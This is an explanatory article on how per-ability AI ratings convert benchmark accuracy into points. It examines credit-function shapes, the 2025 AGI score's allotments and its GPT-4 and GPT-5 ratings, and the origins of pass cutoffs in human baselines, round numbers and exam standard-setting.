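# Pass thresholds and discretized credit in per-ability ratings of AI systems

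## From task accuracy to ability credit

A per-ability rating gives an artificial intelligence (AI) system a level or a number of points for each ability on a list, such as arithmetic, speech recognition or planning. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly high-income countries, rates AI on nine human abilities. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, proposes a profile over ten. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) also uses ten, and adds up the points into a score for artificial general intelligence (AGI).

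Evaluators produce such a rating by choosing the abilities, picking tests for each one, running the system on the tests and converting the results into credit. They also choose the rule for this conversion. Two systems whose test results differ by a couple of percentage points can receive nearly equal credit under one rule, but full credit and none under another.

### Benchmark scores and ability ratings

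A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Its score usually reports accuracy, the share of tasks a system gets right, which depends on the tasks as much as on the system. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of DeepSeek-R1, a language model that averaged 79.8% on problems from a well-known American mathematics competition. That average does not help predict whether the model will solve a particular easy or hard problem, and it is a poor guide to the model's accuracy on other mathematics benchmarks.

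Test designers can also change a system's score without changing the ability being tested. For example, Zhou and colleagues describe combining ten simple additions into a single item and marking it correct only if all ten answers are right. A system that gets 95% of single additions right would pass only about 60% of these items if its errors are independent, although the arithmetic is no more advanced.

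With an ability rating, evaluators try to describe the system itself. *AI Evaluation* (2014) already distinguished ability-oriented from task-oriented evaluation, and argued that the task-oriented kind dominated because general systems were scarce. A program that only plays chess needs only a chess test. For a general system, a profile of abilities has some diagnostic value that an average lacks. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a system with levels 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four abilities, and a task that demands levels 0, 4, 1 and 0. The system's average level is well above the task's average demand, but they would predict failure because the system's second ability is too low.

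Inferring an ability from a benchmark result can go wrong. Few benchmarks test only one ability. *Benchmark Profiling* (2025) uses separate diagnostic datasets for ten abilities to identify which mix of them a benchmark rewards, and treats some overlap between abilities as normal. Zhou and colleagues found that many common benchmarks either require abilities other than the one they claim to measure or don't cover that ability's full range of difficulty.

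A subtler problem is that the same results fit several descriptions. *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) gives the example of a model that does well on legal questions. Its success could count as "general legal reasoning" or, more modestly, as skill at answering legal questions when the test supplies the relevant text. Both descriptions fit every item in the test, but they have different implications when a lawyer asks for research that requires finding current law. Adding more items of the same kind does not show which description is right. An ability label therefore nearly always implies more than the measured accuracy can support.

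### Broad and narrow abilities

Many schemes arrange abilities in two layers. A broad ability is a wide area of cognition, such as working memory or visual processing. It consists of several narrow abilities, which are specific skills such as deduction or speech recognition. Tests usually target narrow abilities, so designers usually assign points to those and add them up to score each broad ability.

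Several of the lists come from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll (CHC) theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists developed by studying which test scores rise and fall together. It places a general factor, *g*, at the top, broad abilities below it and narrow ones at the bottom. Niileksela, Hajovsky and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive–Mathematics Relations*, count 17 broad abilities and more than 70 narrow ones, while *General Ability Level Moderates Cognitive–Achievement Relations for Mathematics* gives about eight and more than 80. Researchers keep revising the taxonomy, and many studies use only part of it. According to McGrew (2023), in *Carroll's Three-Stratum (3S) Cognitive Ability Theory at 30 Years*, the name dates from 1999, when the test author Richard Woodcock negotiated it as an umbrella term for two similar theories, one by Raymond Cattell and John Horn and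 the other by John Carroll. The theorists never fully agreed about *g*, which Horn considered a statistical abstraction and Carroll thought might reflect something biological. Most major individually administered intelligence tests now follow CHC theory. Critics have called the relationship between the theory and the tests circular, since the developers of one family of tests used the theory to design them and then used the resulting data to confirm it. McGrew, who worked on those tests and later co-wrote *A Definition of AGI*, considers the objection moot, and cites an analysis across six test batteries that supported the CHC classification of all but one of 66 tests.

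The theory appeals to AI evaluators as a checklist because it keeps a test battery from covering only what current models do well. Reynolds points out that whether it also describes how abilities are related in machines is a separate question. The broad human abilities were identified from correlations among people's scores, and the correlations among AI systems' scores look different and change over time. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) found that a single component accounted for 92% of the variation across four benchmarks among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 64% among models from September 2024 onwards, when systems trained for extended reasoning arrived. The later group has only four models, so the size of the drop is uncertain, but the result gives little support for treating the human structure as a fixed property of AI.

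Designers differ in how much of the list of human abilities they keep. Zhou and colleagues consider "working memory" and "processing speed" not very informative about machines, although both are broad abilities in the AGI score. Burnell and colleagues draw on neuroscience and cognitive science as well as psychology, and expect some aspects of human cognition to be irrelevant to artificial systems. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) distinguishes CHC theory, which arose independently of any verdict about AI, from AI evaluators' later decisions about how to adapt the tests, how to weight them and what counts as passing. The century of research behind the taxonomy is not evidence for those decisions, which include the rule for turning accuracy into points.

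### The credit function and its four shapes

A credit function converts a test accuracy *a*, between 0 and 1, into a credit *c(a)*. The credit is a number of points between zero and the allotment, the fixed maximum that the scheme gives to one narrow ability. A sensible credit function never falls as accuracy rises, but designers can otherwise choose its shape. A cutoff is a value of *a* at which the credit jumps.

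In an invented example, a test of one narrow ability has 400 items and is worth two points, with a cutoff of "above 85%". A system needs at least 341 correct answers to clear the cutoff, since 340 is exactly 85%. Model A gets 336 right (84%), and Model B gets 344 right (86%).

The simplest function has one step. It gives two points for an accuracy above 85% and none otherwise, so Model A receives 0 and Model B receives 2. A system that moves from 340 correct answers to 341 gains both points, and no other additional correct answer changes its credit.

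A function with several steps has more than one cutoff. If the designers award one point above 60% and a second above 85%, Model A gets 1 and Model B gets 2. The OECD indicators also have several steps, with five levels for each ability. A short description of what systems can do "accurately and consistently" defines each level. Experts compare these descriptions with the available evidence, and they place current AI between levels 2 and 3 across the nine scales. An OECD level doesn't correspond to a single accuracy figure, but progress within a level still leaves the rating unchanged.

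A linear rule gives equal credit for every correct answer. With two points available, *c(a)* = 2*a*, and each of the 400 items is worth 0.005 points. Model A gets 1.68 and Model B gets 1.72. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026), which also takes its domains from CHC theory, similarly averages the domain scores into a value from 0 to 1, and no domain has to clear a cutoff before it counts.

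The smooth S-curve is a compromise. Credit rises slowly at low accuracy, quickly around some chosen centre and slowly again near the top. A common formula is the logistic function, which for this example would be

*c(a)* = 2 / (1 + e^(−(*a* − 0.85)/*s*)),

where *s* sets how gradual the rise is. With *s* = 0.05, Model A gets 0.90 points and Model B gets 1.10. With *s* = 0.01 the curve is steeper and they get 0.54 and 1.46. As *s* shrinks towards zero, the curve turns into the single step. A wide curve has a small defect of its own, because with *s* = 0.05 even a perfect paper earns only 1.91 points unless the designers rescale the function.

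| Shape | Rule in the example | Model A (84%) | Model B (86%) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 2 points above 85% | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Several steps | 1 point above 60%, 2 above 85% | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Straight line | 2 × accuracy | 1.68 | 1.72 | 0.04 |
| S-curve | Logistic, centre 85%, *s* = 0.05 | 0.90 | 1.10 | 0.20 |

The test results are the same in every row, but the difference in credit varies by a factor of fifty. Each shape reflects an assumption about how much credit each level of accuracy deserves. A straight line gives the same credit for an improvement from 20% to 22% as for one from 84% to 86%, which is hard to defend if a system would get 20% by guessing. A single step gives no credit below the cutoff, so a system at 84% is rated no higher than one at 20%. The S-curve avoids both extremes but has two parameters that somebody has to justify.

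Scoring both an essay test and an arithmetic test in points also makes them look comparable, so a reader will naturally add the scores. But Reynolds warns that a common numerical scale does not show that equal gains on two tests represent equal amounts of improvement. This warning applies to all four shapes.

### Observed and true accuracy

The 84% and 86% in the example are observed accuracies, each from one test. A system's true accuracy is the rate at which it would answer questions of that kind correctly in the long run. Evaluators have to estimate it from the observed accuracy.

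The two differ partly because a language model's answers vary between attempts. Repeating the same task can give "wildly different results", as Burnell and colleagues put it, especially when the task has many steps. The other reason is that the 400 items are a selection from all those the designers might have written.

In *New Report* (2026), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines "benchmark accuracy" as performance on the particular questions in a benchmark and "generalized accuracy" as performance across the broader universe of similar questions. If Model B took the same 400-item test a thousand times, its average would be very close to its benchmark accuracy. Its generalized accuracy would still be uncertain, because the runs would include no new questions. True accuracy in the running example means generalized accuracy, since a claim about an ability applies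 to more than the items on the test. Estimates of generalized accuracy have wider margins of uncertainty, and NIST notes that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy without differing significantly in generalized accuracy.

Tasks with the same average accuracy can also differ in how much results vary between repeated runs and between questions. In the NIST analysis, models averaged roughly 83% both on word problems about small tables of data and on judging whether arguments were logically valid. Compared with the logic problems, results on the table problems were more consistent when a question was repeated but varied more from question to question. Repeated runs on the same questions would therefore do more to reduce uncertainty in the average on the logic task, while new questions would do more on the table task.

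Overall accuracy can stay nearly constant while scores on individual questions change. Reynolds reports data from an experiment that added irrelevant context to benchmark questions. Across 32 model-benchmark pairs, the median change in overall score was under one percentage point, because gains on some questions offset losses on others. In the median pair, scores on individual questions changed by an average of nearly seven points. A credit function cannot reflect these changes because its only input is overall accuracy.

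The scheme also treats observed accuracy as true accuracy. Giving Model B two points implies that its true accuracy is above 85%, though random error alone could have put its observed accuracy above the cutoff.

### Why designers choose steps

Steps remain popular for practical reasons. A cutoff and an allotment define the whole rule, so it is simple to state. Many readers also want a rating to show whether the system has the ability. A step does this, while a credit of 1.68 out of 2 leaves them to choose their own cutoff. The OECD wanted indicators that a non-technical audience could understand, and a numbered level with a plain description serves that purpose better than a decimal.

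Ease of checking is another important reason to use pass thresholds. Hendrycks and colleagues specify tasks instead of a fixed dataset, and stress that anyone can assess by hand whether a system can do them. A tester who works through thirty or forty examples can tell a system that gets nearly all of them right from one that gets most of them wrong, which is enough to decide pass or fail in most cases. To award credit that rises linearly with accuracy, the tester would need an accuracy figure, and a sample that small gives only a rough one. Hand testing would not reliably distinguish Model A from Model B, which differ by eight answers in 400.

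## Fixed points for each narrow ability in the 2025 AGI score

Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as an AI whose cognitive abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. They published the definition in October 2025 and revised the paper that December. To measure this, they adapted ten broad abilities from CHC theory, gave each ten points and divided those points among narrow abilities. Each point is one percentage point of the AGI score, so a system that earns every point scores 100%.

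### Ten broad abilities and 47 allotments

Three of the broad abilities resemble school subjects: general knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics. On-the-spot reasoning means solving new problems that learned habits don't cover. Three more abilities concern memory. Working memory means holding and manipulating information in active attention, long-term memory storage means keeping what one learns from recent experience, and long-term memory retrieval means recalling stored knowledge fluently and accurately. Visual and auditory processing include producing images and speech as well as perceiving them. The last ability, speed, is how quickly a system does simple tasks.

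The ten broad abilities contain 47 narrow abilities. Seventeen are worth one point, sixteen are worth two, seven are worth three, six are worth four, and one is worth six. The table lists some of them. "Hallucinations" are false statements that a model presents as fact.

| Narrow ability | Broad ability | Allotment | Sample task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter-word ability | Reading and writing | 1 | Count the r's in "raspberry" |
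| Planning | On-the-spot reasoning | 1 | Fit a 14-day trip around the available flights |
| Commonsense | General knowledge | 2 | Decide whether a sandwich takes longer to make than bread |
| Deduction | On-the-spot reasoning | 2 | Work out from a few statements who comes from Shanghai |
| Speech recognition | Auditory processing | 4 | Transcribe clean and noisy recordings |
| Avoiding hallucinations | Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | Notice that Napoleon never campaigned in South Africa |
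| Retrieval fluency | Long-term memory retrieval | 6 | List as many uses of a pencil as possible in a minute |
| Ten speed abilities | Speed | 1 each | Compute 9 × 10 × 11 quickly |

Every broad ability is worth ten points, so the points for a narrow ability depend a lot on how many others share those ten. Speed is divided into ten narrow abilities and retrieval into two. As a result, moving a mouse pointer fluently earns as much as planning, and avoiding hallucinations earns as much as arithmetic and algebra together.

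Some of the uneven point allotments have a stated reason. Visual working memory is worth four points, while textual and auditory working memory are worth two each, partly because the reading tests already draw on textual working memory and some of the auditory tests draw on auditory working memory. Induction is worth four because the same sort of puzzle is given both in words and as images, with two points for each form.

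### One award, from test to total

To test Commonsense, the evaluator switches off search and other external tools and gives the system two benchmarks in text form. PIQA covers physical common sense, such as how everyday objects behave, and ETHICS Commonsense Morality covers moral judgements that most people share. The system earns two points if its accuracy exceeds 85% on PIQA and 80% on ETHICS. Otherwise it earns zero, because Hendrycks and colleagues specify "no partial credit".

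Suppose the invented 400-item test replaces PIQA, and Models A and B both score 82% on the morality benchmark. Model B, with 86% on the 400-item test, receives two points. Model A, with 84%, receives none, even though it passed the morality benchmark.

General knowledge has four other narrow abilities (science, social science, history and culture), also worth two points each. GPT-5, a model that OpenAI released in August 2025, earned full credit for all of them except culture, where it got one point, for a general knowledge score of 2 + 2 + 2 + 2 + 1 = 9. This score is added to the total without further weighting. If GPT-5 had missed the PIQA threshold by one question, its general knowledge score would have been 7, and its AGI score would have been 55 instead of 57.

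Clearing both cutoffs does not quite guarantee the points. Hendrycks and colleagues usually treat success on a named dataset as necessary but not sufficient, so a grader could in principle withhold the points if the system failed at other everyday questions. For some abilities, they instead treat success on a dataset as sufficient. For example, accuracy above 95% on GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems, is sufficient for both arithmetic points if the system also passes checks for memorised answers and for robustness.

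### What an allotment fixes

A narrow ability with a single cutoff receives either no credit or its full allotment, so its score can change only by the full allotment.

Some abilities' points are awarded in smaller steps. Speech recognition has two steps of two points each, and retrieval fluency has one point for each of six kinds of fluency. No step is smaller than one point, so an improvement worth less than that doesn't change the AGI score. The smallest possible increase is two points for commonsense and four for avoiding hallucinations. Four points is more than GPT-5 earned for all ten speed abilities combined.

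*AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) gives some of the accuracies that earned zero points. Khoja is also a co-author of the AGI score. On part of SPACE, a benchmark of spatial reasoning, GPT-5 scored 70.8%, compared with 43.8% for the older GPT-4o and 88.9% for the average person. The two points for visual reasoning require more than 80% on SPACE and on four other benchmarks, so GPT-5 got zero. On MindCube, a test of keeping track of one's position in a space, GPT-5 scored 59.7% and GPT-4o 38.8%. The cutoff is 90% on a version called MindCube Tiny. On both benchmarks, GPT-5 scored more than 20 percentage points higher than GPT-4o but stayed below the cutoff.

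The points allotted to an ability also cap the credit a system can earn for it. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both get the full two points for textual working memory, although GPT-5 handles much longer texts. Hendrycks and colleagues note that this improvement appears under reading comprehension instead. According to Khoja and Hiscott, GPT-5 is much faster than people at reading, writing and mathematics, but it gets one point for its speed in each, the same as a system that only matched the average well-educated adult.

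### The ratings of GPT-4 and GPT-5

Hendrycks and colleagues rated two models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025.

| Broad ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Where GPT-5 lost points |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 | Half of culture |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 | None |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 | None |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 | Half of induction; adaptation |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 | Auditory; most of visual; half of cross-modal |
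| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 | Everything |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 | Hallucinations; two kinds of fluency |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 | Half of perception; one point for generation; reasoning; scanning |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 | Phonetic coding; rhythm; musical judgement; one point for voice |
| Speed | 3 | 3 | Seven of the ten abilities |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** | |

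On-the-spot reasoning gained the most, with seven points, followed by mathematics and auditory processing with six each. Ten of the thirty points came from visual and auditory processing, where GPT-4 had no score because the rated version could not process images or audio. Much of the increase therefore came from new kinds of input and output. Khoja and Hiscott also list image and audio support first among GPT-5's main improvements, which include a larger context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) and better mathematics.

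To test long-term memory storage, the evaluator presents a story, a face with a name, or a set of instructions, then asks about it in a new session, often after the equivalent of 48 hours or a week of other experience. Internet search stays off. Both models start each session without what they learned in the last one, so they fail nearly every test in this category and score zero, whatever their other strengths.

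Hendrycks and colleagues call these profiles "jagged", meaning that a model does very well in some areas and very badly in others. The credit rule makes them look more jagged than the accuracies alone would. GPT-5 gets full credit for 21 of the 47 narrow abilities, partial credit for eight, and none for 18. The 21 with full credit supply 42 of its 57 points. A profile of measured accuracies would still be uneven, but a score of 70.8% on SPACE would not be at the bottom of the scale.

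The narrow ratings are also less separate than they look in the table, since one weakness can lower several of them. Khoja and Hiscott discuss Raven's Progressive Matrices, the pattern puzzles that the scheme uses to test induction. Leading models score 15 to 40 points higher when they get the puzzles as text descriptions than as images. They do better than most people on the text version but worse than most on the images. This suggests that the models have more trouble seeing the puzzle than finding the rule, yet the missing points count against reasoning. GPT-5 also loses points in visual processing, working memory and speed because of poor vision.

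The ratings also depend on how the evaluators ran the model. They used GPT-5's "Auto" mode. In "thinking" mode, GPT-5 might answer the reasoning questions better but score lower on the speed tests because it often takes a long time to reply.

### The correction from 58 to 57

The first version of the paper gave GPT-5 a total of 58. Its summary table listed five points for working memory, but the component table added up to four: two for textual, none for auditory, one for visual and one for cross-modal. The revised paper gives four in both tables and a total of 57. The revision corrected the arithmetic and was unrelated to GPT-5's performance. An account from October 2025 that gives 58 uses the uncorrected figure.

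The mistake was easy to find because the totals are simple sums of whole-number points, so a reader can check the published score in a minute or two. Checking whether GPT-5 deserved its one point for visual working memory would take far more work.

### Reasons for the design and its stated limits

Hendrycks and colleagues weighted the broad abilities equally because they wanted to reward breadth and did not know which abilities matter most in a machine. In people, tests of on-the-spot reasoning predict performance on many other cognitive tests, which would be a reason to give reasoning more than ten points. The same correlation may not hold for AI systems, so Hendrycks and colleagues kept reasoning at ten. They accept that other weights could be reasonable and that the results depend on the choice. For instance, doubling the weight of mathematics and dropping speed would give GPT-5 64 points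 and GPT-4 28, widening the gap between them from 30 points to 36.

Hendrycks and colleagues define the abilities by tasks instead of by datasets because they think an automatic benchmark usually covers its subject badly. Evaluators can then use the best tests available at the time. Defining abilities by tasks also helps against contamination, where a developer has trained a model on the test questions or on very similar ones. Evaluators are advised to rephrase questions or use different questions of the same kind. However, two ratings made a few years apart may rest on different tests, which may account for part of the difference between the ratings.

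Flexible tests depend more on the grader's judgment. The paper gives sample problems for probability and calculus but no benchmark with a cutoff for either, and GPT-5 receives all four points for them. The two points for the voice ability depend on whether a person thinks the synthesised speech sounds natural. Hendrycks and colleagues expect different people to arrive at different AGI scores and leave readers to judge whether a grader was reasonable, but they do not report how much graders disagree. Until someone measures that disagreement, a difference of two or three points between models rated by different people is weak evidence that one is more capable.

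*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* rates the scheme highly for fixing its ten areas in advance, because nobody can then drop the areas where a favoured system does badly without openly revising the definition. The paper also points out that the definition does not settle whether a system must show an ability unprompted or only when asked.

The score leaves out physical skills such as movement and touch. It does not measure economic value, and Hendrycks and colleagues do not offer it as a forecast of automation. The sample questions are in English, and some of the cultural ones assume an American upbringing. A score of 100% represents someone who has mastered every tested area, not a typical college graduate, so it demands more than the phrase "well-educated adult" suggests. The paper rates no actual people, so there is no measured human score to compare with GPT-5's 57%.

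The most important reservation is that a summed total lets strong abilities make up for weak ones, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues compare a mind to an engine whose weakest part limits its power. In their example, a system with an AGI score of 90% and nothing for long-term memory storage would be perfect in the other nine areas but still have a form of amnesia. They therefore recommend publishing the whole profile along with the total.

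The same problem affects forecasts that use the total. Khoja estimates a 50% chance that a company will publicly release a model with a score above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. In whole points, "above 95%" means at least 96, and a model could score 96 by earning every point except the four for avoiding hallucinations.

### Ratings since 2025

No one appears to have published an AGI score for a model released in 2026. In August 2026 the project website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5.

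Later researchers have reused the old profiles or drawn on other data. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) combines the GPT-4 and GPT-5 ratings differently, but uses scores from 17 benchmarks for four other models, including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1. Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues (2026), in *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, took the figure for machine ability in their equations from GPT-5, the frontier model in the 2025 table, when that model was over a year old.

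The lack of newer ratings became more noticeable in September 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, declared that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described the release as the start of an AGI era. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither named a definition, a test or a threshold. It compares Astra's published results with many proposed tests of general intelligence and finds that nobody has directly evaluated the model on some of the proposed dimensions.

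Those results don't translate directly into AGI points. Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive environments whose goals the system must work out. It scored 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning between requests. Hendrycks and colleagues describe that benchmark as related to their adaptation ability, on which GPT-5 scored zero. But the single point for adaptation depends on a different test, the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which the sorting rule changes without warning and the system must make fewer than 15 errors. Astra would probably earn that point. Its ARC-AGI-3 result is much weaker evidence about the ten points for long-term memory storage, which require remembering information between sessions.

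## Where the cutoffs come from

In the AGI score, the first two points for speech recognition require an error rate below 5.83%, and the physics test requires a score of 5 on two exams. Hendrycks and colleagues took some cutoffs from studies that measured people and others from existing exams. Many of the rest are round numbers with no stated derivation. A cutoff's origin affects what passing it implies and how much the cutoff might have differed if someone else had chosen it.

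### Measured human levels

The appendices of the AGI score label five cutoffs "human-level". *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* points out that comparisons with an average human don't specify which humans, which tasks, or what effort and access to information are assumed. The original studies specify many of these details.

| Test and cutoff | People measured | What they did |
|---|---|---|
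| LogiQA 2.0 (deduction), 86% | Three postgraduate students | 500 questions from the original LogiQA |
| FANToM (theory of mind), 87.5% | Computer science graduate students | 32 sets of questions |
| ToMBench (theory of mind), 85.4% | 20 graduate students | The Chinese version, shared among them |
| LibriSpeech, clean speech, 5.83% errors | Online crowd workers | Short clips, better of two transcripts |
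| LibriSpeech, harder speech, 12.69% errors | Online crowd workers | Short clips, better of two transcripts |

The deduction cutoff matches the human score in *LogiQA* (Liu, Cui and colleagues, 2020), where three students averaged 86% on questions from China's civil service examination. The cutoff applies to a 2023 revision of the test, so it uses a human score from one set of questions as the threshold for another.

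Three people are a small sample for a figure that represents human deduction. Liu and colleagues give only the average, but *JustLogic* (2025), another deduction benchmark, gives some idea of how much people vary. Its 18 participants averaged 73.0%, with a standard deviation of 19.5 percentage points. Each answered only seven questions, so luck alone would produce a standard deviation of about 17 points. Without the effect of luck, the standard deviation between people would be roughly 10 points. If postgraduates varied as much, the average of three would have a standard error of nearly six points. They probably vary less, because the JustLogic group was deliberately chosen to include people with different levels of education. Even with half the variation, three different people could easily have moved the cutoff by three points, which is more than the gap between Models A and B in the running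 example.

The theory-of-mind cutoff of 87.5% comes from *FANToM* (2023), a test about conversations in which some characters miss part of what the others discuss. Volunteers attempted 32 sets of questions, so 87.5% corresponds to 28 correct sets. One correct set more or fewer would have moved the cutoff to 90.6% or 84.4%. If the sets are treated as independent, the 95% confidence interval is about 72% to 95%.

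The scoring rule matters at least as much as the sample. The 87.5% is a score on complete sets, and a set is correct only if every answer in it is right. The volunteers answered three types of question per set, while the corresponding score for models also covers yes-or-no versions of two of them. A June 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 90.3 on the yes-or-no questions about who had access to a piece of information, but only 26.6% on complete sets, even when prompted to reason step by step. Hendrycks and colleagues ask for "an accuracy level at or above 87.5%" without specifying the measure, and a grader who used the wrong one would apply a far easier test.

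*ToMBench* (2024), the other theory-of-mind test, gives credit for each question separately. The 20 graduate students who took it averaged 85.4% across eight tasks, from 70.0% on stories about persuasion to 97.1% on understanding hints. Their average is 86.1% when the questions are grouped by ability instead of by task. Giving credit only when every answer about a story is right lowers the human score by 13.6 points, to about 72%. The FANToM and ToMBench cutoffs differ by only two points but represent quite different standards.

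The students took ToMBench in Chinese, and the researchers used their result for the English version too, citing evidence that native speakers of the two languages do about equally well on such tasks. Each student was paid $15. They saw no practice examples, so their result shows how well people do on a first attempt rather than how well they can do with training.

Training can change a human baseline considerably. In *See What LLMs Cannot Answer* (2024), five undergraduates labelled examples from a benchmark built to expose weaknesses in language models. Their majority vote was right 81% of the time before training. After training they averaged 90.2%, or 92.5% without one person who failed a follow-up test. In the first round of formal labelling, 96.7% of the labels matched the final answers reached after checking and revision. A designer could defend any of these figures as a "human-level"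 cutoff.

Human scores also depend on expertise. On 30 multiple-choice questions about Swiss law in *LEXam* (2025), a bachelor's student scored 60% and a jurist with doctoral training scored 80%. The researchers decided against comparing people and models directly on the open-ended questions, partly because law students learn to write short answers under time pressure, while models have no such limit. Access to information can also affect scores. *OfficeQA Pro* (2026), a benchmark of questions about US Treasury documents, tested three people on 30 questions, both with the relevant pages provided and with a whole archive to search. They averaged 51.1% under one condition and 34.6% under the other.

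The speech cutoffs come from *Deep Speech 2* (2015), which compared a speech recogniser from the Chinese company Baidu with human transcribers. It scored both by word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words in a reference transcript. Two crowd workers transcribed each clip, which usually lasted about five seconds, and could replay it as often as they liked. The researchers kept the better of the two transcripts, so a typical single worker would have had a higher error rate than the published one. A careful professional might have had a lower one.

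The choice of recordings had a larger effect. The same procedure gave an error rate of 4.85% for American and Canadian accents, 12.76% for speakers from European countries where English is not the first language, and 22.15% for Indian accents. Most of the workers lived in the United States, so these figures partly reflect which accents they were used to. The human error rate was 11.84% with real background noise and 31.33% with artificially added noise. Hendrycks and colleagues use 12.69% as the cutoff for noisy audio such as pubs and traffic, although that figure comes from the harder portion of a collection of audiobooks. For conversation, *Automatic Speech Recognition for Non-Native English* (2025) cites human error rates of 5.9% and 11.3% on two parts of the same study.

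In 2015, Baidu's system had an error rate of 5.33% on the clean recordings, low enough to pass the cutoff the AGI score introduced ten years later. It narrowly missed the other cutoff, with an error rate of 13.25%.

All five figures are averages or pooled scores, so some of the people measured may well have scored below the "human-level" line. Such a cutoff is reasonable for showing that a system matches a typical member of the group, but it would be too strict for showing that the system falls within the normal human range.

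### Round numbers

The 80% cutoff for visual reasoning applies to five tests covering spatial reasoning, mental rotation and folding, charts, physical actions, and reading clocks. The point for planning requires a score of at least 90% on two benchmarks, and credit for avoiding hallucinations requires an error rate below 5% on a set of factual questions. The appendices don't show how these cutoffs were derived.

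The same cutoff can be lenient on one test and demanding on another. A cutoff of 80% is about nine points below human performance on SPACE, the spatial test, and ClockBench, the clock-reading test, where people score about 89%. On the reasoning questions in CharXiv, the chart test, people averaged about 80%, roughly equal to the cutoff. The cutoff for LongBench v2, a test of reading long documents, is lower, at 55%, but slightly above the 53.7% that human experts averaged with a 15-minute limit.

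Round cutoffs have the advantage that readers are unlikely to mistake 80% for a precise fact about people, whereas a measured cutoff of 85.4% looks exact even though it depends on 20 students and a choice of how to average their scores. But other round numbers nearby are equally defensible. GPT-5's 70.8% on SPACE, for instance, would have passed a cutoff of 70%.

### How exam boards set a passing score

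Exam boards usually set a pass mark by asking a panel of experts to work through the test. The panel first agrees on a description of a borderline candidate, someone who only just deserves to pass. For an AI rating, this might be an adult who only just has the ability being rated.

The best-known procedure is named after the American psychologist William Angoff, who described it in 1971. In its usual modern form it works as follows:

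1. Each panellist reads an item and estimates the probability that a borderline candidate would get it right.
2. The panellist repeats this for every item. The sum of the probabilities is the number of items the borderline candidate should get right.
3. The organisers average these sums across the panel.
4. The panellists discuss their differences, often after seeing how real candidates did on each item, and revise their estimates.
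5. The average from the last round becomes the recommended cutoff.

In the invented 400-item test, a panellist might give an easy item 0.95 and a hard one 0.60, and reach a total of 332, or 83%. If ten panellists average 340, the cutoff is 85%. If their totals have a standard deviation of 24 items (six percentage points), the standard error of their average is 24/√10, or about 7.6 items (1.9 points). The cutoffs from two such panels would typically differ by two or three points, so one panel might pass Model A and another might fail Model B.

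A more basic problem is that people are not very good at making these estimates. Impara and Plake (1998), in *Teachers' Ability to Estimate Item Difficulty*, asked science teachers to predict how their own pupils would do on a test the teachers knew well. The predictions were not very accurate for the class as a whole and were worse for the borderline pupils, the group the Angoff method depends on.

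The bookmark method, developed in the 1990s, replaces the separate estimates with one decision. The organisers use data from earlier candidates to arrange the items in a booklet from easiest to hardest. Each panellist goes through it and judges whether a borderline candidate would have a good chance, usually defined as two in three, of answering each item correctly. The panellist places a bookmark where the answer changes from yes to no. A statistical model converts that position into an ability level, and the organisers take the median or average across the panel. As in the Angoff method, panellists normally discuss their placements and then place their bookmarks again.

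The chosen success rate should not affect the cutoff, because a panel that requires an 80% chance of success should place its bookmarks earlier than one that requires 50%, and the two should reach the same ability level. The US National Research Council tested this with panels for an adult literacy survey, and reported in *Measuring Literacy* (2005) that panellists did not adjust their bookmarks enough. The success rate in the instructions therefore influenced the cutoff.

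Different methods also give inconsistent results, even when applied to the same test under similar conditions, as the education researcher Richard Jaeger concluded in a 1989 review. Panels are still useful because they produce a written rationale and a measurable level of disagreement, which a round-number cutoff lacks. But they estimate the standard that a particular group of experts would set, and another group may set a different one.

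Either method would also be harder to apply to AI. Panellists can draw on their experience of borderline students, and the bookmark booklet orders items by how hard they are for people, but the items that are hard for models are often different. A panel could still decide what score an adult with the ability would get. However, a model with that score might have missed items that are easy for people and solved ones that are hard for them.

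### Cutoffs borrowed from exams

Hendrycks and colleagues borrow several cutoffs from exams with existing standards. Most come from Advanced Placement (AP), a programme of university-level courses and exams for American secondary-school students run by the College Board. AP exams are scored from 1 to 5, and many universities give credit for a 3 or higher. The AGI score's cutoff is a 5 in subjects such as chemistry, psychology and world history. For writing, the cutoff is 4 out of 6 on essay questions from the GRE, an admissions test for graduate school.

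Hendrycks and colleagues note that a 5 often puts a student at about the 80th percentile or above. That percentile is relative to students who took the course and chose to sit the exam, who are much better prepared than adults in general. They are also young, and someone who scored a 5 in chemistry at 17 might not do so at 40, even with a good education.

An AP score is itself the result of a cutoff. The College Board adds up a candidate's marks and converts the total into a score using boundaries it can revise. Between 2022 and 2024 it reset the standards in several large subjects, moving from a method that relied mainly on small expert panels to one that combines judgments from many more university teachers with data on how students perform in equivalent university courses. The College Board argued that the old standards had become stricter than university grading, while critics saw the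 change as grade inflation.

| AP exam | Years compared | Scores of 3 or higher | Scores of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
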